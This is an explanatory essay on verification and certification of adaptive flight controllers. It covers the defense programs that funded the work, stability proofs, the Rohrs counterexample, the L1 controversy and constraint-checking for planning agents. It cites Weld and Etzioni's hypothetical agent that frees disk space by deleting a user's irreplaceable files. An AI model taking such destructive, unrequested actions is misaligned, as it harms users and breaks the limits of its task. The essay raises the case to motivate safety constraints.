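# Defense research on verifying adaptive autonomy, and what alignment research took from it

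## Adaptive systems and the programs that tried to make them safe

Adaptive flight control uses software that changes its own settings while an aircraft is in the air. Engineers have worked on it since the 1950s, often with money from the US Air Force, the Navy, NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). If an aircraft loses part of its tail, settings chosen for an intact aircraft may become nearly worthless, but a controller that can relearn how the aircraft responds may keep it flyable. But the controller that lands the aircraft is then slightly different from the one that engineers tested on the ground and an authority approved for flight.

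### An aircraft that relearns itself

A simple flight controller works from an error. It compares the motion the pilot has commanded with the motion the sensors report, and moves the control surfaces to shrink the difference. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning*, a set of NASA slides, gives the textbook form. The command *u* depends on the error *e*, on its accumulated sum over time and on its rate of change:

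*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ ∫*e* d*t* + *K*ₔ (d*e*/d*t*)

The three *K*s are gains, the numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts. In an ordinary controller, engineers fix them before flight. An *adaptive controller* is a control program that changes its own parameters or rules while operating. It might alter the gains or add its own correction to *u*.

NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), a fact sheet on a research project of the same name, describes such a controller for a heavily modified F-15 fighter. One part is a neural network, a program that fits a mathematical function to examples. NASA's team trained it on wind-tunnel data before flight, and it stays fixed during flight. Given the flight condition, it supplies the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which express how strongly the aircraft reacts to changes such as a new control-surface angle. An estimation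 routine runs alongside it and calculates the same derivatives from the aircraft's actual behavior. When the two sets differ, as they would after damage, a separate learning network builds up an organized map of corrections. A control algorithm then uses the corrected derivatives to retune the aircraft's handling.

The pre-trained network on its own is a *frozen system*, meaning that its developers trained or tuned it beforehand and it no longer changes in use. The second network does *online learning*, which continues after the system goes into use. NASA flew the frozen part first, on 15 flights in spring 1999, and left the learning part for later. *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) reports that most of the adaptive methods being proposed by 2010 relied on networks that learn online.

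The same kind of algorithm can be used in a frozen system or an adaptive one. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), point out that designers may let a program adapt during development and then freeze it. A neural network with frozen weights is hard to test in the way any complicated program is. If its weights change in flight, testers also have to account for changes made after the test.

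The remaining terms concern how people come to trust such an aircraft. A *specification* is an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. For the F-15, it might require that, with the left half of the tailplane jammed two degrees out of place, the nose still follows the pilot's stick within a stated time and error, and that the learning network never drives a control surface past its limits. *Verification* means showing that the system meets its specification. *Validation* means showing that the specification is what the users need; a test pilot might find that an aircraft that meets its specification is still too sluggish to land in a crosswind. *Verification and Validation of Complex and Autonomous Systems* (Gross, 2016), a set of slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarizes the distinction as whether the engineers built the system right and whether they built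 the right system. Some NASA papers also call the final tests of finished code "validation." *Certification* is an authority's formal acceptance, on stated evidence, that a system may enter use. In the United States, the FAA would have to certify the F-15's relearning controller before an airline could use it in its own aircraft.

### Why certification assumes software that stays the same

The FAA generally certifies American civil flight software using guidelines called DO-178B, which RTCA, a private association of aviation organizations, issued in 1992, and their successor, DO-178C. The FAA also accepts other ways of showing that software is airworthy. Jacklin (2008) notes in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that these alternatives were undefined, so developers generally treated the guidelines as requirements.

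DO-178B doesn't forbid learning or make special demands of adaptive software, but its test method assumes that a program's behavior won't change after testing. Developers write testable requirements, choose inputs, state the output that each requirement calls for, and compare it with what the program produces. They also measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. A pass in the laboratory is informative about later flights only if the program keeps producing the same outputs for the same inputs. The 2006 slides list this as a certification concern, stating that software in the field should duplicate its behavior as tested.

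Learning software is mostly not random. Jacklin observes that an adaptive algorithm should behave predictably if it starts from the same initial conditions and receives the same history of inputs. But nobody can reproduce that history in advance, including the gusts, the jammed control surfaces and the order in which they occur. A controller that has to restart in mid-flight raises the same concern because it may lose what it had learned. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid the words "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" and describe the problem as one of prediction. Engineers can predict an adaptive system's performance only if they know what it has learned so far.

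They give two reasons why testing breaks down. First, the learning part adjusts real-valued parameters, so the number of possible settings is infinite even when the designers restrict the range, and no amount of review and testing can cover them all. Second, testers cannot easily say what the right answer to a given test would be, because it depends on a learned state that they cannot observe. Measuring code coverage does little to help, because the learned behavior depends on the parameter values, and a test suite can run every line of the learning algorithm while covering only a handful of the settings it might reach.

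The difficulty is mostly limited to certain parts of certification. Jacklin sorted the guidelines of DO-178B under 25 headings and marked six as harder for adaptive software than for other software: requirements, performance, verification plans, test cases, the certification plan and the life-cycle records. Source code, configuration control and problem reports are no harder. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study of the same standards, likewise traces the difficulty to requirements-based testing, which assumes that software does not adapt. The same assumption appears outside civil aviation. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the description of a later research program, states that current approaches to assurance presuppose that "once the system is deployed, it does not learn and evolve."

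Rushby (2009) argues in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* that standards like DO-178B work well in conservative fields because they incorporate lessons from earlier systems. There are fewer such lessons to incorporate when designs change faster than experience accumulates.

Aircraft engineers can already vary a controller and still test it, using a method called *gain scheduling*. They work out a set of gains for each of many flight conditions and store the sets in a table, and the flight computer looks up the one that fits the current speed and altitude. The controller is fixed at any single condition, so engineers can test it there. The method requires someone to list the conditions in advance. Jacklin argues that no such list is possible for damage, because the degree of a failure or the size of a hole in a wing can vary endlessly. Jacklin also warns that a controller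 with enough authority to rescue a damaged aircraft can make a healthy one unflyable if its software malfunctions, and that a military operator in restricted airspace might tolerate some failures but a civil operator could not.

### The programs

US government agencies paid for at least nine programs or lines of research on this problem or close to it.

| Program | Sponsor | Dates | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
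| Self-adaptive flight control | Air Force | 1950s–1960s; symposium in January 1959 | Autopilots that adjust themselves as flight conditions change |
| Adaptive agents | Navy (Naval Research Laboratory) | Late 1990s to about 2000 | Quick rechecking of software agents that have altered their own plans |
| Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) | NASA | First flights 1999; still active in 2005 | Neural networks that relearn a damaged aircraft in flight |
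| Software Enabled Control (SEC) | DARPA | Fiscal years 2000–2004 | Control software that adapts in real time to changes in the vehicle and its surroundings |
| VVIACS | Air Force | Solicited March 2002 | A study of what verifying and validating advanced controllers would require |
| Runtime assurance | Air Force | Under way by 2005; still a research area in 2016 | Monitors that replace an untrusted controller with a trusted backup before the aircraft crosses a safety limit |
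| CerTA FCS | Air Force | Under way by 2009 | Earlier detection of design errors and less testing for flight-critical software |
| High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) | DARPA | Solicited February 2012; since completed | Vehicle software with machine-checkable proofs of correctness and security |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Announced August 2017; still listed in May 2022 | Continual assurance for vehicles with components that learn |

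The early work was mainly about getting adaptation to function. *Proceedings of the Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium* (Gregory, 1959) collected 470 pages of presentations from a two-day meeting at the Wright Air Development Center, with speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Honeywell and General Electric. The presentation titles concern the design, analysis and philosophy of adaptive autopilots, and none mentions certification. Air Force contracts then produced *A Survey of the Philosophy and State of the Art of Adaptive Systems* (Cooper, Gibson and colleagues, 1960) at Purdue University and *Application and Evaluation of Certain Adaptive Control Techniques in Advanced Flight Vehicles* (Schuler, Chalk and Schelhorn, 1961) at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Adaptive control also flew on the X-15 rocket plane, which had one fatal accident, in 1967. *Adaptive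 Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) reviewed the plane's record decades later.

Forty years later, assurance was still a secondary goal in NASA's F-15 project. The 2002 fact sheet lists flying a learning controller as the ultimate goal and methods for verifying and validating neural networks as a secondary one. The schedule also slipped. NASA planned to fly its second-generation software in early 2004, but Bodden (2005), in the *Summary Report* of a March 2005 meeting of aerospace control engineers, put the start of those flights in summer 2005.

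DARPA gave verification more weight. Its *Software Enabled Control* (2000), a call for proposals under a five-year, $67 million program, made the verification and validation of hybrid systems one of its two highest priorities. Hybrid systems mix continuous motion with abrupt switches between modes. The program's rationale was much like NASA's. A book on the research, also titled *Software Enabled Control*, argues that damage or failure may require large changes to a controller during operation, and that conventional designs, tuned for normal conditions, fail in unexpected ones.

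From 2002 the Air Force funded assurance as a subject in its own right. The notice for the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Validation and Verification of Integrated and Adaptive Controls Systems (VVIACS) Program* is dated 4 March 2002; a Lockheed Martin presentation three years later uses "Intelligent" instead of "Integrated" in the name. At the meeting that Bodden recorded, David Homan of the Air Force laboratory asked how anyone could certify a decision-making system whose decisions are unpredictable, and described a plan to meet certification needs "by 2015 and beyond."

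Cost was a large part of the motive for this work. In *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems in a Model-Based Development Environment*, Lockheed Martin's slides on CerTA FCS, Storm (2009) put the cost of a full system test at more than $20 a minute. CerTA FCS took its technologies and its goal of a shorter development cycle from VVIACS. Runtime assurance advanced alongside it, and by March 2005 a contractor, Barron Associates, was developing software "wrappers" for the Air Force that monitor flight-critical code and switch to a validated system when something goes wrong. In *Safety Certification Challenges for Future Air Force Systems*, Hoffman (2009) presented a general shift from assurance before flight to assurance during flight, on the grounds that exhaustive testing was neither feasible nor affordable.

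HACMS mainly addressed remote attacks on networked vehicles, and its software did not learn, but it belongs with the other programs because of the evidence it required. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a tool that would generate code and a machine-checkable proof that the code satisfies its specification. DARPA's *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012) dates the solicitation to 23 February 2012. DARPA returned to systems that learn with Assured Autonomy, which it announced on 16 August 2017 (DARPA, 2017). In January 2020, DARPA reported that the program's first phase had lasted 18 months and tested methods on air, land and underwater vehicles (DARPA, 2020). *Assured Autonomy* (2022), from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still listed the program in May 2022.

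A small group of contractors worked on these programs. Honeywell spoke at the 1959 symposium, helped build the software platform for SEC and did half of the FAA's 2016 study. Boeing worked on the NASA F-15, SEC and CerTA FCS.

### Alignment research and the kinds of evidence

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The worry is much older, but the field took shape in the mid-2010s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a technical agenda in 2014, and the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, circulated an open letter with a list of research priorities in January 2015. Alignment researchers start with a harder specification problem than flight-control engineers do. Engineers can write much of an F-15 controller's specification in numbers, but nobody has an exact specification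 of what a general-purpose assistant should do. Both fields deal with systems that learn part of their behavior and operate in situations their designers cannot list beforehand. The 2014 and 2015 agendas cite some of the research on adaptive systems, so the claim that alignment researchers neglected it has to be checked against the documents.

Several kinds of evidence help establish whether an adaptive system is safe, and they are not interchangeable. A mathematical proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. Those assumptions include an *environment model*, the mathematical description of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the guarantee doesn't hold where the real vehicle differs from that model. Simulation lets engineers test failures that would be too dangerous to test in flight, and it can include the real flight computer or a pilot. It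 also depends on a model, and it covers only the scenarios someone thought of.

Flight tests replace the model with real air, but only at a limited number of points. NASA's 1999 flights with the frozen network stayed between about Mach 0.6 and 0.9 at 15,000 feet and between about Mach 0.85 and 1.4 at 35,000 feet. An accident proves that a particular failure can happen, and a good investigation can find the mechanism, but one accident is weak evidence of how often to expect another. An operator needs a long service record to estimate that rate, and the record applies to the version and conditions that the fleet actually flew. Certification studies examine what an authority could reasonably accept and where the available evidence falls short of it.

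There is less evidence about how far alignment research drew on this work. A citation shows that an author knew of a paper, or at least of its title, and citation counts across whole fields show how common that was. Neither explains why researchers took another route. The best sources for that are the agendas and essays in which they gave their reasons at the time.

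## Stability proofs for controllers that adapt

Engineers flew adaptive controllers before they could prove much about them. In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) repeat an older nickname for the 1950s, the "brave era," when new ideas went to flight test after very little analysis. The MIT rule, a common method of the time, moves each gain in whichever direction currently reduces the squared error, but it does not guarantee stability. The next step in a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) is controllers designed with Lyapunov's stability theory, which made proofs possible.

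### Following a reference model

Many of those proofs concern *model reference adaptive control*. The designer writes a simple equation, the reference model, for how the aircraft should respond to a command. The flight computer solves this equation during flight, and the controller adjusts its gains to reduce the difference between the model's response and the aircraft's.

The smallest useful example has one state *x*, which could be a roll rate, and one control input *u*:

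*x*′ = *ax* + *u*

The prime means "rate of change." The constant *a* describes what the vehicle does when nobody controls it. If *a* is positive, any small motion grows. The designer doesn't know *a*. The reference model is

*x*ₘ′ = −*x*ₘ + *r*

where *r* is the pilot's command, and the controller is

*u* = −*kx* + *r*

with one adjustable gain, *k*. A designer who knew *a* would set *k* to *a* + 1, because the vehicle would then obey *x*′ = −*x* + *r*, exactly like the reference model. An adaptive controller starts from a guess and corrects it, using the error *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ:

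*k*′ = *g e x*

The adaptation gain *g* sets how fast the controller learns. If *x* is positive and exceeds the model's value, the feedback is too weak, so *k* rises.

To see whether this works, write κ for the gain error, *k* − (*a* + 1). Subtracting the reference model from the vehicle's equation gives

*e*′ = −*e* − κ*x*

The first term shrinks the error. The second could push it either way, and its size depends on the unknown *a*. The proof gets around this with a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity whose failure to grow proves that a system stays stable. Here it combines the tracking error and the gain error:

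*V* = *e*²/2 + κ²/(2*g*)

Because *a* is constant, κ changes at the same rate as *k*. So

*V*′ = *e e*′ + κ*k*′/*g* = *e*(−*e* − κ*x*) + κ*ex* = −*e*²

The designer picked that update rule because it makes the two terms containing κ cancel. *V* can never increase, so *e* and κ stay bounded. The reference state *x*ₘ is bounded whenever the command is, so *x* is bounded too.

The integral of *e*² over all time can't exceed the starting value of *V*, and *e*′ is bounded in this system. By a result called Barbalat's lemma, these two facts imply that the error *e* goes to zero. The bound on *e*′ is needed to rule out a curve made of ever-narrower spikes of height one, which can enclose a finite area without settling to zero. Hovakimyan and colleagues prove a slightly more general version in the same way.

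In an example with *a* = 1, *g* = 1 and *r* = 0, the vehicle is unstable and the pilot wants it to stay still. The initial values are *x* = 1, *x*ₘ = 0 and *k* = 0. The reference state stays at zero, so *e* equals *x*, and the ideal gain is 2.

| Time (seconds) | State *x* | Gain *k* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.62 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.69 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.36 | 0.14 |
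| 3 | 0.10 | 2.41 | 0.09 |

The motion grows by 41 percent before it shrinks, because the feedback can't stabilize the vehicle until *k* passes 1. *V* falls throughout, even while the motion grows, because the gain error is then shrinking faster than the tracking error is growing. The state then decays to zero, as the proof requires, and the gain settles at about 2.41.

### What the proof leaves open

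The final gain is wrong because the update *g e x* is zero once *x* reaches zero, so the gain stops changing. With a steady command of *r* = 1, the state would instead settle at 1, and the error could stay at zero only if κ were zero, so *k* would converge to 2. One steady command is enough to determine one gain, but a controller with more gains needs a more varied input. Control engineers call an input that is varied enough *persistently exciting*.

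The proof also puts no useful limit on the transient, the motion before the system settles. For this run the equations have an exact solution, in which *x* peaks at √(1 + 1/*g*) and *k* ends at 1 + √(1 + *g*). With slow learning, *g* = 0.01, the state climbs to ten times its starting value before the controller brings it back down. With *g* = 100 the state barely rises, but the gain ends at about 11, more than five times what the vehicle needs. The proof covers both cases, even though an aircraft might break up in the first.

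High gains matter because the proof assumes a simplified vehicle. Its environment model has one state, an input that acts immediately with known strength, a perfect sensor and a constant coefficient *a*. On a real aircraft, the actuators lag, the wings bend and signals arrive late. Engineers call real behavior that the environment model omits *unmodeled dynamics*. These dynamics are usually fast and small enough to ignore at low gain, but a high gain amplifies them.

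### Rohrs's counterexample

By 1980 several groups had proved stability for much broader classes of adaptive controllers than the one above. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues argued in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) that none of these controllers could be trusted in practice. The Air Force, the Navy and NASA paid for this research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

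Rohrs and colleagues objected that all the proofs assumed the designer knew the vehicle's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between the control input and the measured output. In the simplest case, this assumption guarantees that the part of the system driven by the gain error lags by no more than a quarter of a cycle at any frequency. They pointed out that nobody knows a physical system that well at high frequencies.

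Their test case was

*y* = [2/(*s* + 1)] · [229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229)] *u*

in the standard notation in which 1/(*s* + 1) stands for a lag of one second. The controller's designer knows only about the first factor. The second is a well-damped extra lag that dies away about 15 times as fast, and it has almost no effect on slow motions. The reference model is 3/(*s* + 3). The controller has two adjustable gains, *u* = −*ky* + *hr*. (The paper gives *k* the opposite sign.) If the first factor were the whole vehicle, *k* = 1 and *h* = 1.5 would match the reference model perfectly.

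This vehicle is easy to control with fixed gains. The standard stability test for a third-order system shows that, even with the extra lag, the vehicle stays stable until *k* reaches about 17, so a fixed controller with *k* = 1 has a large margin. Rohrs and colleagues started the adaptive controller at *k* = 0.65 and *h* = 1.14, also well inside the stable range, and simulated it with different commands and with different disturbances added to the output. The runs below come from the corrected version of the paper.

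| Command *r* | Disturbance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Diverged within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | None | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Diverged |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Output seemed to settle, then diverged after several hundred seconds |
| 0 | Constant, 3.0 | Output settled with a lasting error for a long time, then diverged |

These runs involve two mechanisms, one of which depends on frequency. At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles per second, the vehicle's response lags by half a cycle (180 degrees), so corrections reinforce the motion they should oppose. The adaptation law multiplies the error by a measured signal, accumulates the product and multiplies by the signal again. For a steady oscillation, this acts as an amplifier whose strength grows with time. Eventually the oscillation sustains itself and the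 output diverges, even though the gains at that moment would have been safe if frozen. At 8 radians per second the lag is only 133 degrees, and the command alone did not make the output diverge.

The other mechanism, *parameter drift*, does not require a disturbance at a particular frequency. A disturbance in the measured output enters the update rule twice, once through the error and once through the signal that multiplies the error. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, with amplitudes *A* and *C* and a phase difference φ, the product of the two waves averages ½*AC* cos φ. The controller accumulates that average, so the gain moves steadily in one direction while the disturbance lasts.

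Suppose the sensor in the one-gain example reads 0.1 too high, with *a* = 1, *g* = 1 and *r* = 0 as before. The measured state *z* now serves as both the error and the signal, so *k*′ = *z*², which is never negative. The vehicle settles where *z* is about −0.1/(*k* − 1), and the gain keeps rising slowly, with (*k* − 1)³ growing by roughly 0.03 per second. The gain would take about nine hours to reach 11. During that time the measured error shrinks, and anyone watching it would conclude that the controller was improving. The drift never destabilizes the idealized vehicle, but with Rohrs's extra lag the loop goes unstable once *k* passes about 26, after roughly six days. With a sensor error ten times as large, that would take an hour and a half. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found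 the same relation in their own system, where the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so a smaller disturbance delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

The 1982 paper reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths, but those simulations contained errors. In an earlier version of the journal paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thanked Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic for finding the errors, and used disturbances between 0.1 and 3.0. The correction makes the size of the effect much less alarming, but doesn't change the mechanisms behind it.

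Control theorists also disagreed about the explanation. In a commentary published with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström of the Lund Institute of Technology argued that the trouble came from trying to learn two gains from a constant command, which has enough information for only one. The gains can then end up anywhere along a curve of equally good pairs, and disturbances push them along it. A strong enough sinusoidal command at a low frequency would hold them in place. Hovakimyan and colleagues also call the original explanation incomplete, but they accept its practical point that adaptive algorithms of the time had no way to limit how fast the control loop reacted.

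In 1983 Rohrs and colleagues wrote that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods unless someone fixed how they reacted to disturbances. They softened this conclusion in 1985, allowing for practical use where a designer could guarantee stability by other means, possibly by "switching to known stable backup controllers." The Air Force later funded a similar arrangement called runtime assurance.

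### Repairs and their costs

The counterexample led to a decade of work on drift. Each of the four main repairs either loses part of the original proof's guarantee or requires information the designer may not have.

A *dead zone* stops the learning whenever the error is smaller than a threshold, because small errors are probably noise. In the example with the faulty sensor, a threshold of 0.05 stops the gain at 3, but with a threshold of 0.001 the gain can climb to 101, far beyond the point where the extra lag makes the loop unstable. The designer therefore needs some idea of how large the disturbances will be. Any error below the threshold can also persist forever. Jacklin lists switching off learning at small errors among the ad hoc techniques that engineers try in simulation, and notes that its effect is hard to verify analytically.

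*Leakage*, which control theorists also call σ-modification, adds a steady pull toward zero:

*k*′ = *g*(*ex* − σ*k*)

With σ = 0.01, the faulty sensor no longer causes endless drift, and the gain comes to rest near 1.75. The cost shows up when nothing is wrong with the sensor. The pull continues after the error has vanished, so the controller gradually forgets the gain it needs. In the unstable example the state settles at a distance of 0.1 from zero and stays there. The Lyapunov argument changes accordingly. For *a* = 1,

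*V*′ ≤ −*e*² − σκ²/2 + 2σ

so *V* must fall when the errors are large but may rise when they are small. Leakage therefore gives up the guarantee of zero error in exchange for boundedness under disturbances. A variant called e-modification scales the pull with the size of the error, so that the controller forgets less when it is tracking well. Hovakimyan and colleagues credit both methods with addressing drift but say that neither limits the speed of the control loop, the deeper fault that Rohrs had exposed.

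*Projection* confines each gain to a range fixed in advance. If an update would carry the gain past the edge of the range, the controller discards the excess. Within the range, learning continues as before, and the original proof still holds if the range contains the ideal gain. That is hard to guarantee when the damage is unforeseen. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, a set of NASA slides, warns that stability can still be a problem when the vehicle's dynamics change substantially. Nguyen also notes that both projection and damping methods such as leakage make the aircraft follow commands less closely.

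A cap on the gains also doesn't obviously help with Rohrs's first run, in which the output diverged while the gains were still in the safe range. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later proved, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, that a smoothed form of projection does give robustness to unmodeled dynamics. Their result is for linear vehicles with constant coefficients, and the controller must measure every state.

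In *persistent excitation*, the designer adds a probing signal to the commands to supply the missing information the gains need to converge. If they converge quickly enough, the system can tolerate some disturbance and modeling error, though Rohrs and colleagues caution that the amount "may be extremely small." The probing signal also has to be mainly at low frequencies. The inputs they used to cause instability would have passed the usual test for sufficient excitation.

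Jacklin observes that a good controller deprives itself of the data it needs to learn, because once it has removed the error, the small movements that remain mostly reflect sensor noise. A probing signal improves learning by disturbing steady flight, which passengers would notice. Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding a perturbation or switching off adaptation so that the controller doesn't fit a model to bad data.

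None of these repairs shows how close the system is to going unstable, which certification authorities routinely ask about ordinary controllers. Engineers measure this with a *gain margin*, the factor by which the loop's strength could rise before it went unstable, and a *phase margin*, the extra lag it could tolerate. Commercial aircraft makers compute both at every operating point of a gain-scheduled controller. Nguyen points out that standard Lyapunov theory provides neither. It establishes that *V* doesn't grow, which can be true even of a system close to instability. Some methods try to estimate margins for adaptive systems, but Nguyen describes them as difficult to apply in practice and some Lyapunov-based predictions as too conservative to use.

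### The L1 dispute

Naira Hovakimyan, Chengyu Cao and their collaborators designed *L1 adaptive control* to supply those missing margins. They wanted a controller that adapts fast enough to keep the transient small without the usual loss of robustness.

They show that, in a simplified case where *a* is known and the controller has to learn only an unknown disturbance, the phase margin of standard model reference control shrinks toward zero as *g* grows. By their formula, the loop can tolerate an extra delay of about a tenth of a second when *g* is 10, but only about a thousandth when *g* is 1,000. Before L1, engineers used simulation to look for a compromise. In the late 1990s, Air Force and Boeing teams used large numbers of randomized runs to find the best learning rate for each flight condition.

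The L1 design changes the worked example in two places. It replaces the reference model with a predictor, which uses the current gain estimate to forecast the real vehicle's state:

*p*′ = −*p* + *u* + *kx*

The controller then learns from the prediction error, with *k*′ = *g*(*x* − *p*)*x*. This change alone makes no difference, because with the old control law the predictor behaves exactly like the reference model. Its purpose is to keep the learning stable whatever control signal the designer chooses, and so to permit the other change, a low-pass filter on the control signal:

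*u*′ = ω(*r* − *kx* − *u*)

The filter passes only the parts of the correction with frequencies below about ω to the vehicle's actuators, however sharply *k* changes.

Hovakimyan and colleagues then prove bounds that hold at every moment, including during the transient. If the predictor starts at the true state, the prediction error never exceeds the initial gain error divided by √*g*. In the worked example, the initial gain error is 2 and *g* = 10,000, so the bound is 0.02. The vehicle's state and control signal also stay within a distance proportional to 1/√*g* of an ideal reference system. The filter must be fast enough to keep that reference system stable. The stability condition uses the L1-norm, which relates the peak of a system's output to the peak of its input and gives the method its name. For *a* = 1, any ω above 4 satisfies the condition. In the simplified disturbance case, as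 *g* increases, the phase margin approaches 90 degrees and the gain margin approaches a factor of two.

This appealed to anyone who had to certify an adaptive controller, because engineers could predict its response beforehand, and a faster computer would make the prediction tighter. In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) tested a version of Rohrs's counterexample in flight. The team included Lena Valavani, who had co-written the original counterexample.

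Other control theorists thought the claims were wrong. Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, analyzed a simple vehicle with fully measured states and found that adding the filter made the bounds on performance and robustness worse than those of the standard scheme. They also objected to very high adaptation gains, which make the learning equation "stiff," with changes so rapid that a computer may solve it inaccurately or unstably. By their analysis, high gains also make the controller less robust to unmodeled dynamics, the opposite of what its designers claimed. *What is L1 adaptive control* adds that filters were already in use in adaptive control, in forms that keep the ideal tracking properties, and calls some of the published comparisons misleading.

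The sharpest criticism came from Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *L1–"Adaptive" Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*. A PI controller uses only the error and its accumulated sum, the first two terms of the textbook formula, with fixed gains. Their argument takes two lines in the worked example. The vehicle's equation can be rearranged as *x*′ + *x* = *u* + (*a* + 1)*x*. Substituting this into the filter equation, with *r* = 0, gives

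*u*′ = −ω(*x*′ + *x*) − ωκ*x*

and accumulating both sides over time gives, apart from a constant,

*u* = −ω*x* − ω∫*x* d*t* − ω∫κ*x* d*t*

The first two terms are a PI controller with both gains equal to ω. They don't contain *a*, so an engineer could build that controller without any learning. The learned gain appears only in the last term, through κ*x*, and Ortega and Panteley prove that κ*x* goes to zero whenever the system stays bounded. They also prove that if the PI controller can't stabilize the vehicle, the L1 controller can't either. For *a* = 1, the PI controller stabilizes it for any ω above 1. In their earlier *Comments on L1-adaptive control*, they used similarly simple examples to question the claimed performance gains.

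In a response on a University of Illinois web page, Hovakimyan's group expressed regret that a leading journal had accepted the paper by Ioannou and colleagues, called its theoretical claims "still plainly wrong," and referred readers to separate rebuttals of that paper and of Ortega and Panteley's comments. The university's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* addresses PI control more specifically. For a known linear system with an unknown disturbance, it describes the L1 structure as a PI controller with two modifications, the prediction error and the filter. Raising the accumulating gain in an ordinary PI controller improves performance but reduces robustness. In the L1 version, the filter determines the balance between the two, so the gain can be as high as the computer allows, and the controller can compensate for rapid changes. The Q&A acknowledges that there is no established way to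 choose the best filter.

In *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers*, Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström (2014) compared L1 adaptive control with the standard schemes. They acknowledged that when the controllers adapt only to an input disturbance, the whole system is linear, so "adaptive" may be the wrong word. In *Comments on 'comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers'*, Ortega, Panteley and Bobtsov (2015) replied that the claim of a "new architecture" was specious.

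The two sides agree on more of the mathematics than their language suggests. In their 2011 article, Hovakimyan and colleagues rewrite the controller of their ideal reference system without any unknown parameter and compare it to a disturbance observer, a standard linear design. In the worked example, the rewritten controller is the PI controller that Ortega and Panteley derived. The L1 system gets closer to the reference system as *g* grows, so faster learning makes it behave more like a controller that doesn't learn.

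So the critics have the better case for a linear vehicle with constant coefficients and fully measured states. A fixed controller that gives nearly the same response is much easier to test and certify. Their proof doesn't settle how L1 compares with a fixed controller on a nonlinear aircraft whose behavior changes quickly, where Hovakimyan's group says L1 has its main advantage. Engineers still depend heavily on simulation for such aircraft. Konatala, Müller and colleagues were preparing a learning controller for a Cessna Citation when they wrote *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024). They chose simulation because they knew of no established analytical method for judging how good an adaptive control law is.

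## Proofs for agents that rewrite their own plans

Lyapunov proofs suit a controller that adapts by adjusting numbers. Many autonomous systems must also choose between separate tasks, such as collecting samples and sending data, and they may adapt by adding, removing or reordering steps. In the late 1990s Diana Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, worked at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington on proofs for software agents that change their plans in this way. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) set out to build agents that adapt to surprises, stay within fixed rules and still respond quickly.

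### Turning the First Law into something a program can check

The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had asked how a real program could obey such a law. The Office of Naval Research helped pay for both projects.

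In one of Weld and Etzioni's scenarios, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent does so by deleting irreplaceable files. An agent with a full numerical model of what its user values could avoid this, but it might have to compare every possible plan to find the best one. They proposed two simpler kinds of constraint.

A *dont-disturb* constraint forbids the agent to make a condition false at any step. Let *C* be the condition, *W*₀ the state of the world at the start and *W*ⱼ its state after the *j*th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every object that *C* could apply to,

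if *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is true in every later *W*ⱼ

For the disk, *C* could be "this file is on tape, or it still exists." A *restore* constraint is weaker because it applies only when the plan has finished, so the agent may uncompress a file to read it as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. Dont-disturb constraints override the user's orders, and the user's orders override restore constraints.

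The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. Deleting a file breaks the disk constraint unless the file is on tape, so the planner can either copy the file to tape or look for another way to free space. The test takes little computation, and its running time grows with the number of effects the action has times the length of the constraint.

Both constraints measure harm against the starting state. If one private file is already readable by everyone, the agent doesn't have to fix it, but it must not expose any others. Dont-disturb constraints therefore can't contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

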